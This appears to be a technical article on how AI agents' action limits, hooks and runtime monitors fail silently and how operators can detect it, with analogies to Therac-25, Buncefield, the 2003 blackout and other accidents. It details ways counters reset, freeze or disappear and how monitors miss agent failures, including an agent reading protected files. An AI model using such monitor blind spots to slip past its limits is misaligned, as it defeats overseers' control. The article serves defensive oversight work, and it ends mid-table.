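| Typo that crashed a hook | The developer was reading the logs for another reason | One developer's account |
| No plugin hooks after compaction | Someone analysed the session's transcript | A user's issue, which Anthropic closed as "not planned" |
| Blocking code ignored in 19 of 19 calls | Theory Delta ran tests | Theory Delta's own result |
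| No hooks in Cursor's command-line version | The agent read protected files | One user's report |
| Hooks that fail on large files | The hook failed with an error | Cursor replied that it had filed a bug |
| Hooks that reported success but saved nothing | The user compared the log with the missing files | The user's diagnosis; Cursor had suspected a separate fault in reloading the settings |
| Unreadable refusal treated as permission | The user reported that the command ran | Cursor confirmed it |

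Anthropic's "not planned" label means that the company didn't intend to work on the issue, and doesn't settle whether the fault was real.

The reported status of the limit or hook didn't alert anyone in any of these cases. People found the faults by reading code, running tests or checking another record, such as a list of calls, an error log or a file that should have existed. Faults in systems that keep no such record are much less likely to be reported, so these cases can't show how common each kind of fault is. Lost updates and NaN totals don't appear in the table, but this is only weak evidence that they are rare, because both can occur without an error message.

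## What happened when counters and gauges failed silently in other industries?

Much of the evidence about faulty agent counters comes from individual users who couldn't see inside the software. Accidents in older industries are better documented. In each of the four below, the operators' display looked normal, but other evidence contradicted it.

### The Therac-25 and a count that returned to zero

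The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated patients with a beam of electrons or converted the beam into X-rays to reach deeper tissue. Hospitals installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson later noted in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

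The six accidents did not all have the same cause. A counting fault explains the last one, at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State on 17 January 1987. The patient was due to receive 86 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), with 4 and 3 rads from two exposures to check his position on film and 79 rads from the treatment.

After the film exposures, the operator entered the room and rotated the machine's turntable to its "field-light" position to check the beam's alignment. In this position, a mirror sits in the beam's path instead of the target needed for X-ray treatment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position. The console displayed "beam ready", so he turned the beam on.

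The console showed no dose, and after 5 or 6 seconds the machine paused. The operator pressed one key to continue, as the software allowed after a pause. The machine paused again, and the patient reported a burning sensation in his chest. The console still showed a total of 7 rads, all from the film exposures. AECL later estimated that each attempt had delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so the patient may have received about a hundred times the prescribed dose. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April from complications related to the overdose.

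The software should have kept the beam off while the turntable was in the wrong position. It did this in three steps:

1. While the machine was getting ready, a setup routine ran several hundred times. Each pass added one to a variable called Class3.
2. Another routine read Class3. Any value other than zero meant that it should check the position of the turntable. Zero meant that everything was consistent, so it skipped the check.
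3. If the check found the turntable in the wrong position, the routine set a flag that blocked the beam.

Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 gave 0. Every 256th pass therefore set Class3 to 0, and the software skipped the position check. At Yakima, the operator gave the "set" command during one of these passes, and the software turned on the beam at full energy.

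The software only tested whether Class3 was zero and didn't use the count itself, so AECL fixed the fault by setting Class3 to the same nonzero value on every pass.

Leveson and Turner call this a type of race condition, a fault that depends on the relative timing of two processes. A class handout from NYU (2026) contradicts this by reproducing the fault in a short program with only one process, where the count still rolls over and the check is still missed. The handout is more convincing, and the difference matters to anyone building a counter because an indivisible addition, the remedy for lost updates, would not have stopped Class3 from returning to zero.

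The fault was very hard to reproduce. The software started its tasks every 0.1 second. If the setup routine ran once in each cycle, Class3 returned to zero about every 26 seconds and stayed there for a tenth of a second. A "set" command at a random moment would then have had a 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with a zero. A tester would have had a 68% chance of missing the fault in 100 attempts, (255/256)^100, and would have needed about 770 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. In AECL's tests after the accident, the machine appeared to work perfectly, and the company found the fault only when it turned from the hardware to the code.

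Although the counter was at zero only briefly each time, the defect may have existed for a long time. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration thought it had probably also caused an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. AECL had blamed that accident on a microswitch, modified the switch and told users the machine was now safer.

An independent sensor on the turntable would have exposed the fault, because its reading would not have depended on Class3. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended such a sensor in September 1985, before the two overdoses at the Yakima hospital in December 1985 and January 1987. In February 1987, AECL announced that it would add one, along with a circuit that checked the turntable's position without using the software.

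The company's previous machine, the Therac-20, had related software faults, but its hardware interlocks physically prevented an unsafe beam. The interlocks prevented injuries, but they also hid the faults, which nobody recognised until after the Therac-25 accidents.

### Buncefield and a gauge that stopped moving

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank could hold 6 million litres. A gauge showed the fuel level on a screen in the control room. A separate switch, set higher up, was supposed to sound an alarm and close the pipeline valves if the level rose too far.

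The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators of major industrial hazards, gives the following timeline:

| Time | In the tank | Level on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 18:50 | Delivery begins | Rises |
| 03:05 | Filling continues | Stops rising |
| 05:37 | Petrol spills from vents in the roof | Still below the alarm levels |
| 06:01 | More than 250,000 litres have escaped, and the vapour explodes | Still below the alarm levels |

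The vapour cloud had grown to about 360 metres across. Members of the public and tanker drivers noticed it before the control room did. When someone pressed the fire alarm, a water pump started, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one. The fire engulfed over 20 tanks and burned for five days.

The tank gauge at Buncefield was stuck for 2 hours and 32 minutes before the tank overflowed. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the flow rate as 550 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, flowed in after the gauge stuck.

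Three alarms were supposed to warn the supervisors as the level rose, but all three used the stuck gauge. Its reading never reached even the lowest alarm level, so none of them sounded. The supervisors relied on the alarms to tell them when to act, so they had no particular reason to check the reading. The gauges had a single screen, which could show the full status of only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others. Even a supervisor who looked might have seen nothing odd, because a tank that is not being filled also shows a steady level.

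Another site controlled the pipeline filling the tank, and the supervisors couldn't see whether it was running or how fast. Knowing this would have helped them. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

The gauge had also shown signs of being unreliable, sticking 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top of its range and letting it settle again, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor, but nobody found the underlying cause. Because the gauge always started working again, staff did not record every fault, and the operations manager didn't know how often it stuck.

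The high-level switch had a different problem. It had a lever for testing, which worked as follows:

- Raised, the lever set off the alarm circuit, as a high level of petrol would.
- Horizontal, it left the switch ready for use.
- Lowered, it disabled the switch. This position existed only because the same model could also detect low levels.

A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the horizontal position. The contractor's staff thought it was there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Without it, the lever could be left lowered after a test or fall later. The switch could therefore stop working minutes after a test had shown that the alarm circuit worked. The depot had installed this switch in July 2004, 17 months before the explosion.

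Comparing the gauge's reading with the amount of petrol flowing in would have exposed the stuck gauge. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the two disagreed. Checking the lever after each test would have exposed the disabled switch, but only to someone who knew what the lowered position meant. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal.

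Five companies were convicted over the accident and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to *Buncefield response* from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The Competent Authority attributes both technical failures to poor management, including the failure to keep a proper record of faults.

### The 2003 blackout and alarms that never came

On 14 August 2003, a blackout struck parts of the United States and Canada where an estimated 50 million people lived, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It started in northern Ohio, in the area served by the electricity company FirstEnergy. The company's operators relied on software to sound an alarm when something went wrong on their network, and they didn't know that the software had stopped working that afternoon.

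The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) explains that a coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at the same time. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The program kept running but stopped processing events, which piled up until the server failed. The backup server that took over failed too.

The times below come from *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the task force's interim report, except for the server failures and the flickering lights, which come from IT World Canada.

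| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after 14:14 | The alarm software fails |
| 14:41 | The main alarm server fails, and the backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | The first of three major FirstEnergy lines touches a tree and shuts down, with no alarm |
| 15:42 | The control room's lights flicker, which alerts staff |
| 15:46 | Only a large, deliberate cut in supply around Cleveland and Akron might still prevent the blackout |
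| 16:06 | The loss of another line starts an uncontrollable cascade |

FirstEnergy's alarms had been dead for nearly an hour and a half when the lights flickered. For about the first 50 minutes, the company had not yet lost any of the three lines, so a quiet alarm screen matched their condition. After 15:05 it no longer did, but the operators couldn't tell from the screen. eWeek's *Blackouts Begin at Home* quotes the task force's finding that the operators "did not know that they were operating without alarms". People had telephoned to warn them that conditions were getting worse, but according to The Register, the operators discounted the calls because they trusted their own systems.

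The fault would have been hard to find in advance because the two processes had to collide within a window of milliseconds. GE Energy, which made the software, said that customers had used it for more than three million hours without triggering the fault. Its engineers took about eight weeks to identify the fault, and could reproduce the failure only by adding delays to the code while feeding in alarms. Mike Unum, a manager at the company, doubted that more testing would have helped. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, blamed developers for ignoring a large body of research on making software robust.

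The operators could have noticed that the alarms had stopped working without knowing about the fault. If someone had regularly sent a harmless test event through the software and looked for the resulting alarm, the first test after the failure would have exposed it. Checking only that the program was running might not have revealed the failure, since a program in an endless loop is still running. *How and Why the Blackout Began* criticises FirstEnergy for having no procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools worked or to test the tools effectively after repairs.

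A second monitoring tool was out of action that afternoon for a much simpler reason. MISO, which coordinated grid reliability across the region, used a program called a state estimator to work out the condition of the network from incomplete measurements. It normally ran every five minutes. At about 12:15 the program produced a poor result, and an analyst turned off its automatic timer while he looked for the cause. He corrected the data, ran the tools by hand and had good results by 13:07, but he went to lunch without turning the timer back on.

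Nobody noticed that the program had stopped until about 14:40, when it had missed about 18 scheduled runs. When it restarted, it failed again, this time because its record of another power line was out of date. MISO's tools were not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade. The analyst had tested the calculation but not the schedule that started it. A display showing the time of the last automatic run would have exposed the mistake as soon as one run was late.

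The silent alarms were only part of the cause. FirstEnergy had not kept trees away from its lines, and working alarms would not have prevented the first line from touching one, but they would have given the operators a chance to react during the 41 minutes before 15:46. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American body that sets reliability standards for the grid, does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and places responsibility on the people and organisations whose decisions allowed such failures to have these consequences. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat also needs to know why an alarm system could stop without anyone noticing.

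### Three Mile Island and a lamp that reported a command

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

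A lamp in the control room was lit while the valve was receiving electrical power to open. When the control system cut the power, the lamp went out and the valve should have closed. The lamp was not connected to any sensor on the valve, so it would have gone out whether or not the valve moved. The operators saw that the lamp was dark and assumed the valve was shut.

The presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed another valve on the same line. The loss of water led to a partial meltdown of the reactor core.

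A sensor that measured the valve's actual position would have exposed the problem at once. The operators did have indirect evidence, including high temperatures in the pipe downstream of the valve, which are a sign of escaping steam or hot water. But the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the readings seemed less unusual than they were. US regulators later required nuclear plants to give operators a direct indication of whether such valves were open.

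The tank display at Buncefield also had a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the valves on all the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several of the supervisors didn't know this.

### Four patterns

In each of these four accidents, a protective system failed in a different way but still appeared to work. Each failure has a counterpart among the agent faults described earlier.

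| Pattern | Accident | Corresponding fault in an agent's action counter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped counter | Therac-25 | The count returns to zero during a run, for example after a compaction, and the agent gets a new allowance. |
| Frozen reading | Buncefield | The count stays at 40 because the harness no longer saves new values, while the agent keeps acting. |
| Silence taken for health | 2003 blackout | The code that warns of an approaching limit has stopped, and the operator assumes that the agent is well below the limit. |
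| Status that reports intent | Three Mile Island | The dashboard shows "Action limit: on, 200 calls" because someone chose that setting, whether or not the harness enforces it. |

A counter can also literally wrap around to zero. If a developer stores an agent's count in one byte, which holds values up to 255, and sets the limit at 300, the count can never reach the limit. A limit of 200 would work, so the fault could stay hidden until someone raised the limit.

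The patterns can occur together. At Buncefield, the frozen reading kept the alarms from sounding, and the supervisors took this to mean the tank still had room.

A wrapped or frozen count can show up in a record of its past values as a sudden drop or a long flat stretch. A missing alarm leaves no value to examine, and a status line copied from the settings never changes. To find those two faults, someone has to test the system, for example by telling it to raise a test alarm or stop a test run, and check whether it does.

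## How can a stalled counter be noticed from the records?

Passive detection means looking for signs of a fault in data a system already produces, without deliberately testing it. For an action limit, this data includes the stored count, its past values and other software's records of the same run. In the earlier example, the counter froze at 40 ten minutes into the run. The agent was making 4 calls a minute, which left 40 minutes to repair the counter before the agent passed its limit of 200.

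### The age of the last update

The simplest sign is the time since the count last changed. Prometheus is an open-source monitoring system that reads values from other programs at regular intervals. *Instrumentation*, its guide for developers, recommends that a program publish the time an event happened and let the monitoring system calculate how long ago that was. If the program publishes 14:10 as the time of the last update and then gets stuck, the monitoring system can still calculate the time since then correctly. If it had instead published "12 seconds since the last update", the figure would stay at 12 seconds.

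The published time has to be when the stored count last changed. If the Cursor hooks that reported success but saved nothing had recorded when they finished, they would have published a new time after every action. It is safer for a separate program to read the stored count and record when it changes. Prometheus' *Functions* describes `changes()`, which returns the number of times a value changed within a chosen period, so it returns zero for a frozen counter.

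A count stays the same when the counter has stalled, but also when the agent is doing nothing, so the operator has to decide how long it can go unchanged before someone investigates.

### How long a silence is suspicious

Suppose calls arrive randomly and independently at a steady average of 4 a minute. The chance of no call in t minutes is then exp(-4t). To keep the chance of a false alarm at one in a million for each gap between calls, the operator solves exp(-4t) = 0.000001, which gives t = ln(1,000,000) / 4 = 13.8 / 4, or about 3.5 minutes.

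| Minutes without a new call | Chance that a working counter shows such a gap | Calls a frozen counter would miss in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 55 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,000 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 1.2 million | 14 |
| 5 | 1 in 490 million | 20 |

With a threshold of 3.5 minutes, the alarm would sound about 13.5 minutes into the run, which leaves more than 36 minutes for the repair. An eight-hour run contains about 1,920 gaps, so the operator could expect one false alarm in roughly 600 such runs. A slower agent needs a longer threshold for the same false-alarm chance, about 14 minutes at one call a minute.

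The monitoring system can also cause false alarms when it fails to read a value. As a rule of thumb, Prometheus suggests waiting at least 5 minutes before an alert fires. For this agent, waiting the extra minute and a half would leave about six more calls uncounted.

A silence threshold detects only a count that stops completely. If lost updates slow the count from four a minute to one, it never stays still for the 3.5 minutes needed to trigger the alarm.

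### Why long-running tools break the calculation

An agent usually waits for the results of its tool calls before it requests more, so one slow tool leaves a gap between calls. Under the formula, a ten-minute gap has a probability of exp(-40), or about 4 in a billion billion, but one appears every time the agent runs a test suite that takes ten minutes.

Slow calls are common enough to matter. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of recorded coding-agent sessions, found that 70% of Claude's tool calls took less than a second, while 4.9% took more than a minute and accounted for 92% of total tool time. The average call across all the agents in the study took 16.8 seconds. If Claude's average was similar, its calls of more than a minute averaged about five minutes (16.8 × 0.92 / 0.049 = 315 seconds), well over the 3.5-minute threshold. A run of 200 calls with this mix would include about ten such calls.

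The rate of tool calls can also change during a run. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that agents typically begin by inspecting files and data and later turn to making changes. It also reports that a tool call can be a quick look at a file or a job delegated to another agent, and that the delegated jobs averaged more than 56 seconds on one benchmark. A call rate measured in the first ten minutes may therefore be wrong for the rest of the run.

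A longer threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. With a threshold of 30 minutes, the operator would learn of the frozen counter at minute 40, after it had missed about 120 calls. If the counter had frozen at minute 25 instead, the alarm would come at minute 55, five minutes after the run passed its limit. Camunda suggests comparing the time an agent has spent waiting for a tool with the time that tool normally takes. This is better than using one threshold for every tool, but it requires a second record of which tool is running.

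### A flat count while other activity continues

An operator can check for a stalled counter without relying on elapsed time by comparing the count with a second record, such as the transcript. If the harness has added ten new tool results to the transcript and the count hasn't changed, the counter has missed ten calls, whether they took two minutes or two hours. If neither has changed, the agent may be waiting for a slow tool.

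At 4 calls a minute, a threshold of ten results would detect the frozen counter after about two and a half minutes. It would not trigger during the ten-minute test suite, because no results arrive in that time. Detecting the stuck gauge at Buncefield required the same kind of comparison.

The action count and the activity log need to come from different code. If one hook produces both, a crash in that hook stops both, and the agent appears idle. When every signal has stopped, the records look the same whether the agent is idle or the monitors are dead, which is one reason to use heartbeats.

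### Counts that fall

The number of actions an agent has taken in a run can't go down. Prometheus' *Metric types* defines a counter as a value that can only increase or return to zero on a restart. If the count falls from 120 to 0 in the middle of a run, something has reset it.

Standard monitoring tools can hide such a fall. People usually plot how fast counters rise rather than their raw values. Prometheus' `increase()` function adjusts for resets, and PromLabs' *How Exactly Does PromQL Calculate Rates?* (2021) explains that the software calculates rates as if the resets had never happened. This is sensible for web traffic, where a restarted server shouldn't look like a collapse in visitors, but misleading for an action limit. If a compaction resets the count at 120 and the agent then makes 40 more calls, the graph correctly shows about 160 calls. But the monitor compares only the 40 with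 the limit of 200, so it will allow 160 more.

An alert for resets therefore has to use the raw count. An operator can also compare the adjusted total with the raw count. A gap as large as 160 against 40 indicates a reset, but small differences are normal because `increase()` estimates the values at the edges of the period and can return fractions. PromLabs also notes that Prometheus permanently loses any additions made between its last reading and a reset. With one reading a minute, this agent would lose at most about four calls at its average pace.

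Infrequent readings can miss a reset. If the count falls from 8 to 0 and climbs to 10 before the next reading, the record shows 8 followed by 10.

### Counts that disappear

An alert that fires when the count exceeds 180 does nothing if there is no count. The documentation for Grafana, software for dashboards and alerts, distinguishes two forms of this problem. If a query returns no data at all, Grafana raises a special alert by default. If only some of the series (the separate streams of readings, for example one per agent) disappear, Grafana keeps the affected alert in its last state for two rounds of checks, then changes it to normal and removes it from the screen.

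If the alert was firing at the time, Grafana also sends a notification that it has been resolved. Suppose an agent reaches 185 calls, the alert fires, and the program that publishes the count crashes. A few minutes later, the operator could receive a message that the problem is over while the agent keeps running with no visible count. The notification includes a note that gives a missing series as the reason, but the operator has to know to look for it.

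Grafana chose this behaviour because parts of a cloud system appear and disappear all the time, and an alert for each disappearance would be a nuisance. Grafana suggests a query that finds every series present in the past 24 hours but absent for the past 10 minutes. Agent runs also end all the time, so this query would flag every run that finished normally. An operator could narrow it to runs that the harness still lists as active.

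Prometheus recommends publishing a value of zero before anything has happened. Otherwise, a run that has not yet made any tool calls looks the same as a run whose counter never started.

Software that collects evidence, like an alert, can treat missing data as a normal result. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a working agent system, describes diagnostic tools that a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) had blocked for weeks. The tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as "normal/empty".

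### Reconciling the count with the transcript

Reconciliation means comparing the count with an independent record of the same actions. This can reveal a counter that misses some actions as well as one that has stopped completely. The comparison has to allow for calls that have started but not yet returned a result. Some counters add one when a call starts and others when it ends, so a correct count can lie anywhere between the number of finished calls and the number of started calls.

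```
every minute, for each running agent:
    finished = tool calls in the full transcript that have a result
    count    = the value stored by the limit
    started  = tool calls in the full transcript, finished or not

    ok = (finished <= count) and (count <= started)

    if not ok now, and not ok at the previous check:
        raise an alarm
```

If the transcript shows 123 calls started and 120 finished, any count from 120 to 123 passes. A count of 40 fails, and so does a count of 90 from a counter that loses every fourth update. If the count is NaN, both comparisons are false, so the alarm sounds.

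The order of the three readings matters because the agent keeps working while the check runs. Since all three numbers can only rise, the program reads the finished calls first and the started calls last, so that a call that starts or ends between readings doesn't make a correct count look wrong. The harness may still write to the transcript slightly late, so the program raises the alarm only after a second failed check.

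Three details can spoil the comparison:

- **Compaction.** The check needs a full log that the harness only ever adds to, because the compacted history omits earlier calls.
- **Definitions.** LangChain's run count includes calls that the middleware blocked, so a check on that count has to include them too. Prometheus similarly advises developers to be consistent about whether they count requests at the start or at the end.
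- **Calls that never ran.** The transcript may contain a request that the harness ignored. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, examined 469 runs in which commercial models called no tools. In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer in the same response, and the test harness accepted the answer without carrying out the action. The check should therefore count calls that the harness executed, whatever the agent wrote about them.

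### Other independent records

A transcript written by the harness shares some of the harness's faults. If a tool call bypasses the harness, it will probably be missing from both the count and the transcript, so comparing the two won't reveal the omission. Records kept outside the harness can reveal the missing call.

| Record | Who writes it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
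| Full transcript | The harness | Hooks that never ran, lost updates, values that the harness didn't save | Operations inside a script, calls that bypass the harness |
| Tool-server log | The server that runs the tool | Calls that took a route the counter doesn't cover | Tools on other servers or on the agent's own computer |
| Provider's usage figures | The company that runs the model | An agent that is still working after its local records have stopped | The exact number of tool calls, if the figures cover only tokens |

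Prometheus recommends monitoring a service from both the client's side and the server's, since a difference between them helps locate a fault. For tool calls, the client's and server's counts may differ for harmless reasons, such as automatic retries. If the harness gives each call an identifier and reuses it on every retry, the operator can match the two records call by call.

Usage figures are too coarse for this kind of matching, but they are useful as a second signal of activity. Steady token use alongside a flat count is suspicious, though not proof of a stalled counter, because an agent can write a long answer without using any tools.

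Operators can also compare settings with what is running. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, the largest class of incidents involved operational steps people had skipped and diagnostic blind spots. It had eight cases and the longest silences. The system's developers responded with a program that compares the declared settings with the scheduled jobs and services it can observe. At first the program only raised alerts. After a week without differences, it could correct later ones automatically. For an action limit, a similar program could check that every running agent has a counter process attached. This would catch a counter that never started, but not one that runs and counts wrongly.

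### Gray failure

Engineers of large cloud systems use the term "gray failure" for faults that health checks miss. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They define a gray failure as a situation in which at least one user of a system observes that the system is unhealthy while the system's own observer finds it healthy. The user can be a person or another program.

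| | Users see no problem | At least one user sees a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Health check finds no problem** | The system works, or has a minor hidden fault | Gray failure |
| **Health check finds a problem** | Early warning or false alarm | Recognised failure, such as a crash |

In one Azure case, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had severe network problems, from causes such as a faulty driver. The monitoring program still received their regular heartbeats, because these travelled by a local route that didn't use the broken connection. It therefore classed the machines as healthy, and nothing repaired them until a customer complained. Huang and colleagues say from experience that such gray failures are behind most cloud incidents, though they give no count.

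The frozen counter starts in the top left of the table and becomes a gray failure when someone notices that the run has passed 200 calls. If nobody looks, it never meets the definition, which requires a user to observe the fault. An action limit is therefore harder to monitor than a network connection, whose users quickly notice when it stops working. Reconciliation addresses this by having a program check the count as an attentive user would.

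Huang and colleagues similarly advise operators to collect several measures of health instead of relying on a heartbeat alone, and to measure things that approximate what users experience. Azure, for example, can send test messages between servers to see whether the network delivers them, though too many can overload a system that is already performing poorly. They also recommend combining reports from many components, because each may detect only part of a fault. Huang later presented Panorama, which analyses a program's code to turn any of its components into an observer of the others.

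Agent software has the same weakness. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in software that connects applications to language models, gives the example of a program that drops one of the user's messages on the way to the model. The model returns a well-formed answer based on an incomplete conversation, and the web server records a success. The catalogue is small and contains only two silent failures, but one of them is a race condition like those that cause lost updates.

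### What monitors of agent behaviour catch and miss

Two 2026 studies measured how well runtime monitors detect an agent's failures. Neither tested whether anyone would notice that the monitor itself had failed, so their detection rates don't apply to stalled counters.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step. It bases the prediction on the text of each step, the model's confidence in its words and details of the action. Each surprising step adds to a running total, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from other healthy runs. Scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds. Dubey tested this and other monitors on 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, with three local models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper is inconsistent about how many runs used real tools,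 giving 770 in one place and all of them in another.

The main monitor's success depended on the kind of failure that Dubey had introduced:

| Failure | Share detected, across datasets |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| The agent drifts from its goal | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Tool errors follow one another | 17–100% |
| A tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| The agent receives the wrong document | 0–20% |

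The monitor also depended heavily on the model used to calibrate it. When Dubey moved it to another model without recalibrating it, it distinguished failed runs from healthy ones no better than chance and raised alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model restored most of its accuracy. This fault would not be silent, because an operator would soon notice so many false alarms.

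In a further 30 runs, Dubey introduced no faults but made the model's choices more random. Eleven runs failed, seven of them through silent aborts, in which the agent stopped without completing the task. The behavioural monitors missed these. A five-line check, which flagged a run only if its last step was empty or an unanswered tool call, caught all seven with no false alarms in the 30 runs. Seven cases are few, but the result makes sense because a monitor that scores unusual steps cannot score a missing one, whereas the completion check tests for what a finished run should contain.

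Dubey also tested fixed checks, forms of reconciliation that recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results and tested whether it had made every required call. They caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The behavioural monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 11 of the 63. On 120 new runs, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms.

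Gurram tested a simpler monitor, which stopped a run at the second tool error or when the final answer contained a number that no tool had returned. To see what it missed, Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, this raised the share of wrong answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In a separate comparison, the part of the monitor that reacts to errors fired on 3.2% of 374 corrupted runs and on 3.5% of the same tasks without corruption. It did not detect the corruption because the corrupted calls ran normally and produced no errors.

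Even the monitor's apparent successes came mostly from withholding many answers. On 475 tasks with checkable answers, it stopped GPT-4o-mini on 186. Without the monitor, the model had answered 100 of those 186 wrongly, but stopping 186 tasks at random would be expected to catch 130 wrong answers. Gurram withdrew a claim made in earlier versions of the paper that the monitor reduced hallucination on every model that called tools.

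The frequency of a monitor's alarms can help show that it has stopped working. If a monitor normally fires on 3.5% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of 130 in a row without an alarm is about 1%. For a monitor that fires on 17% of healthy runs, as Dubey's did, 25 in a row without an alarm are about as unlikely. Dubey's fixed checks raised no false alarms, which makes them better monitors, but an operator can't tell from a series of healthy runs whether they have stopped working.

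## How should heartbeats and watchdog timers be built?

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals, so a missing signal indicates a fault. A watchdog timer is an independent timer that acts unless the program it watches resets it in time. With both, silence is a warning, whereas FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 took silence to mean that their network was healthy. But a program can keep sending heartbeats or resetting its watchdog while an action counter is frozen, depending on which code sends the signal or resets the timer.

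### The basic mechanisms

Suppose a counter program sends heartbeats to a monitor on another computer.

1. Every 10 seconds, the counter program sends a short message.
2. The monitor records when the message arrives.
3. The monitor regularly compares that time with its own clock.
4. If no message has arrived for a set period, called the timeout, the monitor raises an alarm.

The monitor has to run step 3 on its own schedule. If it checked the time only when a message arrived, it would never detect that the messages had stopped.

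A watchdog timer is often a small piece of hardware next to a processor. It counts down from a fixed value, such as 30 seconds, and working software resets it before it reaches zero, which engineers call "kicking" the watchdog. If the software hangs, the timer reaches zero and restarts the processor.

Restarting the program can weaken an action limit, because a count kept only in memory returns to zero. The program therefore needs to reload the count from storage, or the watchdog needs to raise an alarm instead of restarting the program.

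### What a heartbeat proves

The easiest heartbeat to add comes from a background thread, a part of a program that runs alongside the rest. The thread sends a message every 10 seconds. Each message proves that the process exists and that the network works, but not that the counting code still works. In the earlier example, where the counter freezes at 40, the monitor would receive another 240 heartbeats on schedule before the agent reached its limit 40 minutes later.

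A developer could instead have the counting code send a message after each update. Each message shows that the update code ran as far as the line that sends it. If a hook never starts, the messages stop. However, the Cursor hooks that reported success but saved nothing could have kept sending them. Like the silence thresholds above, this method needs a long timeout to allow for slow tools.

A heartbeat can also carry data. Every 10 seconds, the program reads the stored count and sends it with a sequence number that rises by one with each message. After the counter freezes, messages 61 and 62 both arrive with a count of 40. The rising sequence number shows that the sender is working. The monitor can compare the unchanged count with the transcript to tell a stalled counter from an idle agent.

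| What happens | Heartbeat from a background thread | Message after each update | Heartbeat with count and sequence number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counter program crashes | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The program runs, but its counting code doesn't | Continues | Stops | Continues with a flat count |
| The counting code runs but saves nothing | Continues | Continues | Continues with a flat count |
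| The agent waits ten minutes for a tool | Continues | Stops, which may cause a false alarm | Continues with a flat count and no new tool results |

The sequence number also reveals delivery problems. If message 65 follows message 62, the network has lost two messages. If message 62 arrives repeatedly, something is resending an old message. If the number returns to 1, the sender has restarted, and the monitor should check that the restart did not erase the count.

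The program has to send the same stored value that the harness compares with the limit. If it sends a separate copy from its own memory, that copy could rise to 200 while the stored value stays at 40. The heartbeat can also include the limit and the time of the last comparison, so that the monitor can detect when the comparisons have stopped. These values help only if the monitor checks them rather than just noting that a message arrived.

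### The watchdog in the 2005 Toyota Camry

In September 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry sped off a highway exit in Oklahoma and hit an embankment. The crash severely injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial of *Bookout v. Toyota* in October 2013, two software experts testified for the plaintiffs that the car's electronic throttle system was defective, criticizing its watchdog among other things.

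The main processor ran 24 tasks, pieces of software that took turns using it. One, called Task X at the trial, calculated how far to open the throttle and performed most of the safety checks. Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, explain that if Task X died, the throttle could stay open and the accelerator pedal would have no effect. In one test with the cruise control set to 68 miles an hour, the death of a task made the car accelerate past 90, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds.

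A hardware timer interrupted the processor at regular intervals, and the short routine that handled each interruption also reset the watchdog. The routine ran whether or not the tasks were alive, much like a heartbeat from a background thread, so the watchdog could not detect the death of Task X. Koopman (2014), the plaintiffs' other software expert, describes resetting a watchdog from such a routine as usually a bad sign in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*.

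Barr's slides list what happened when each of the 24 tasks died:

| Response | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The watchdog reset the engine computer | 1 |
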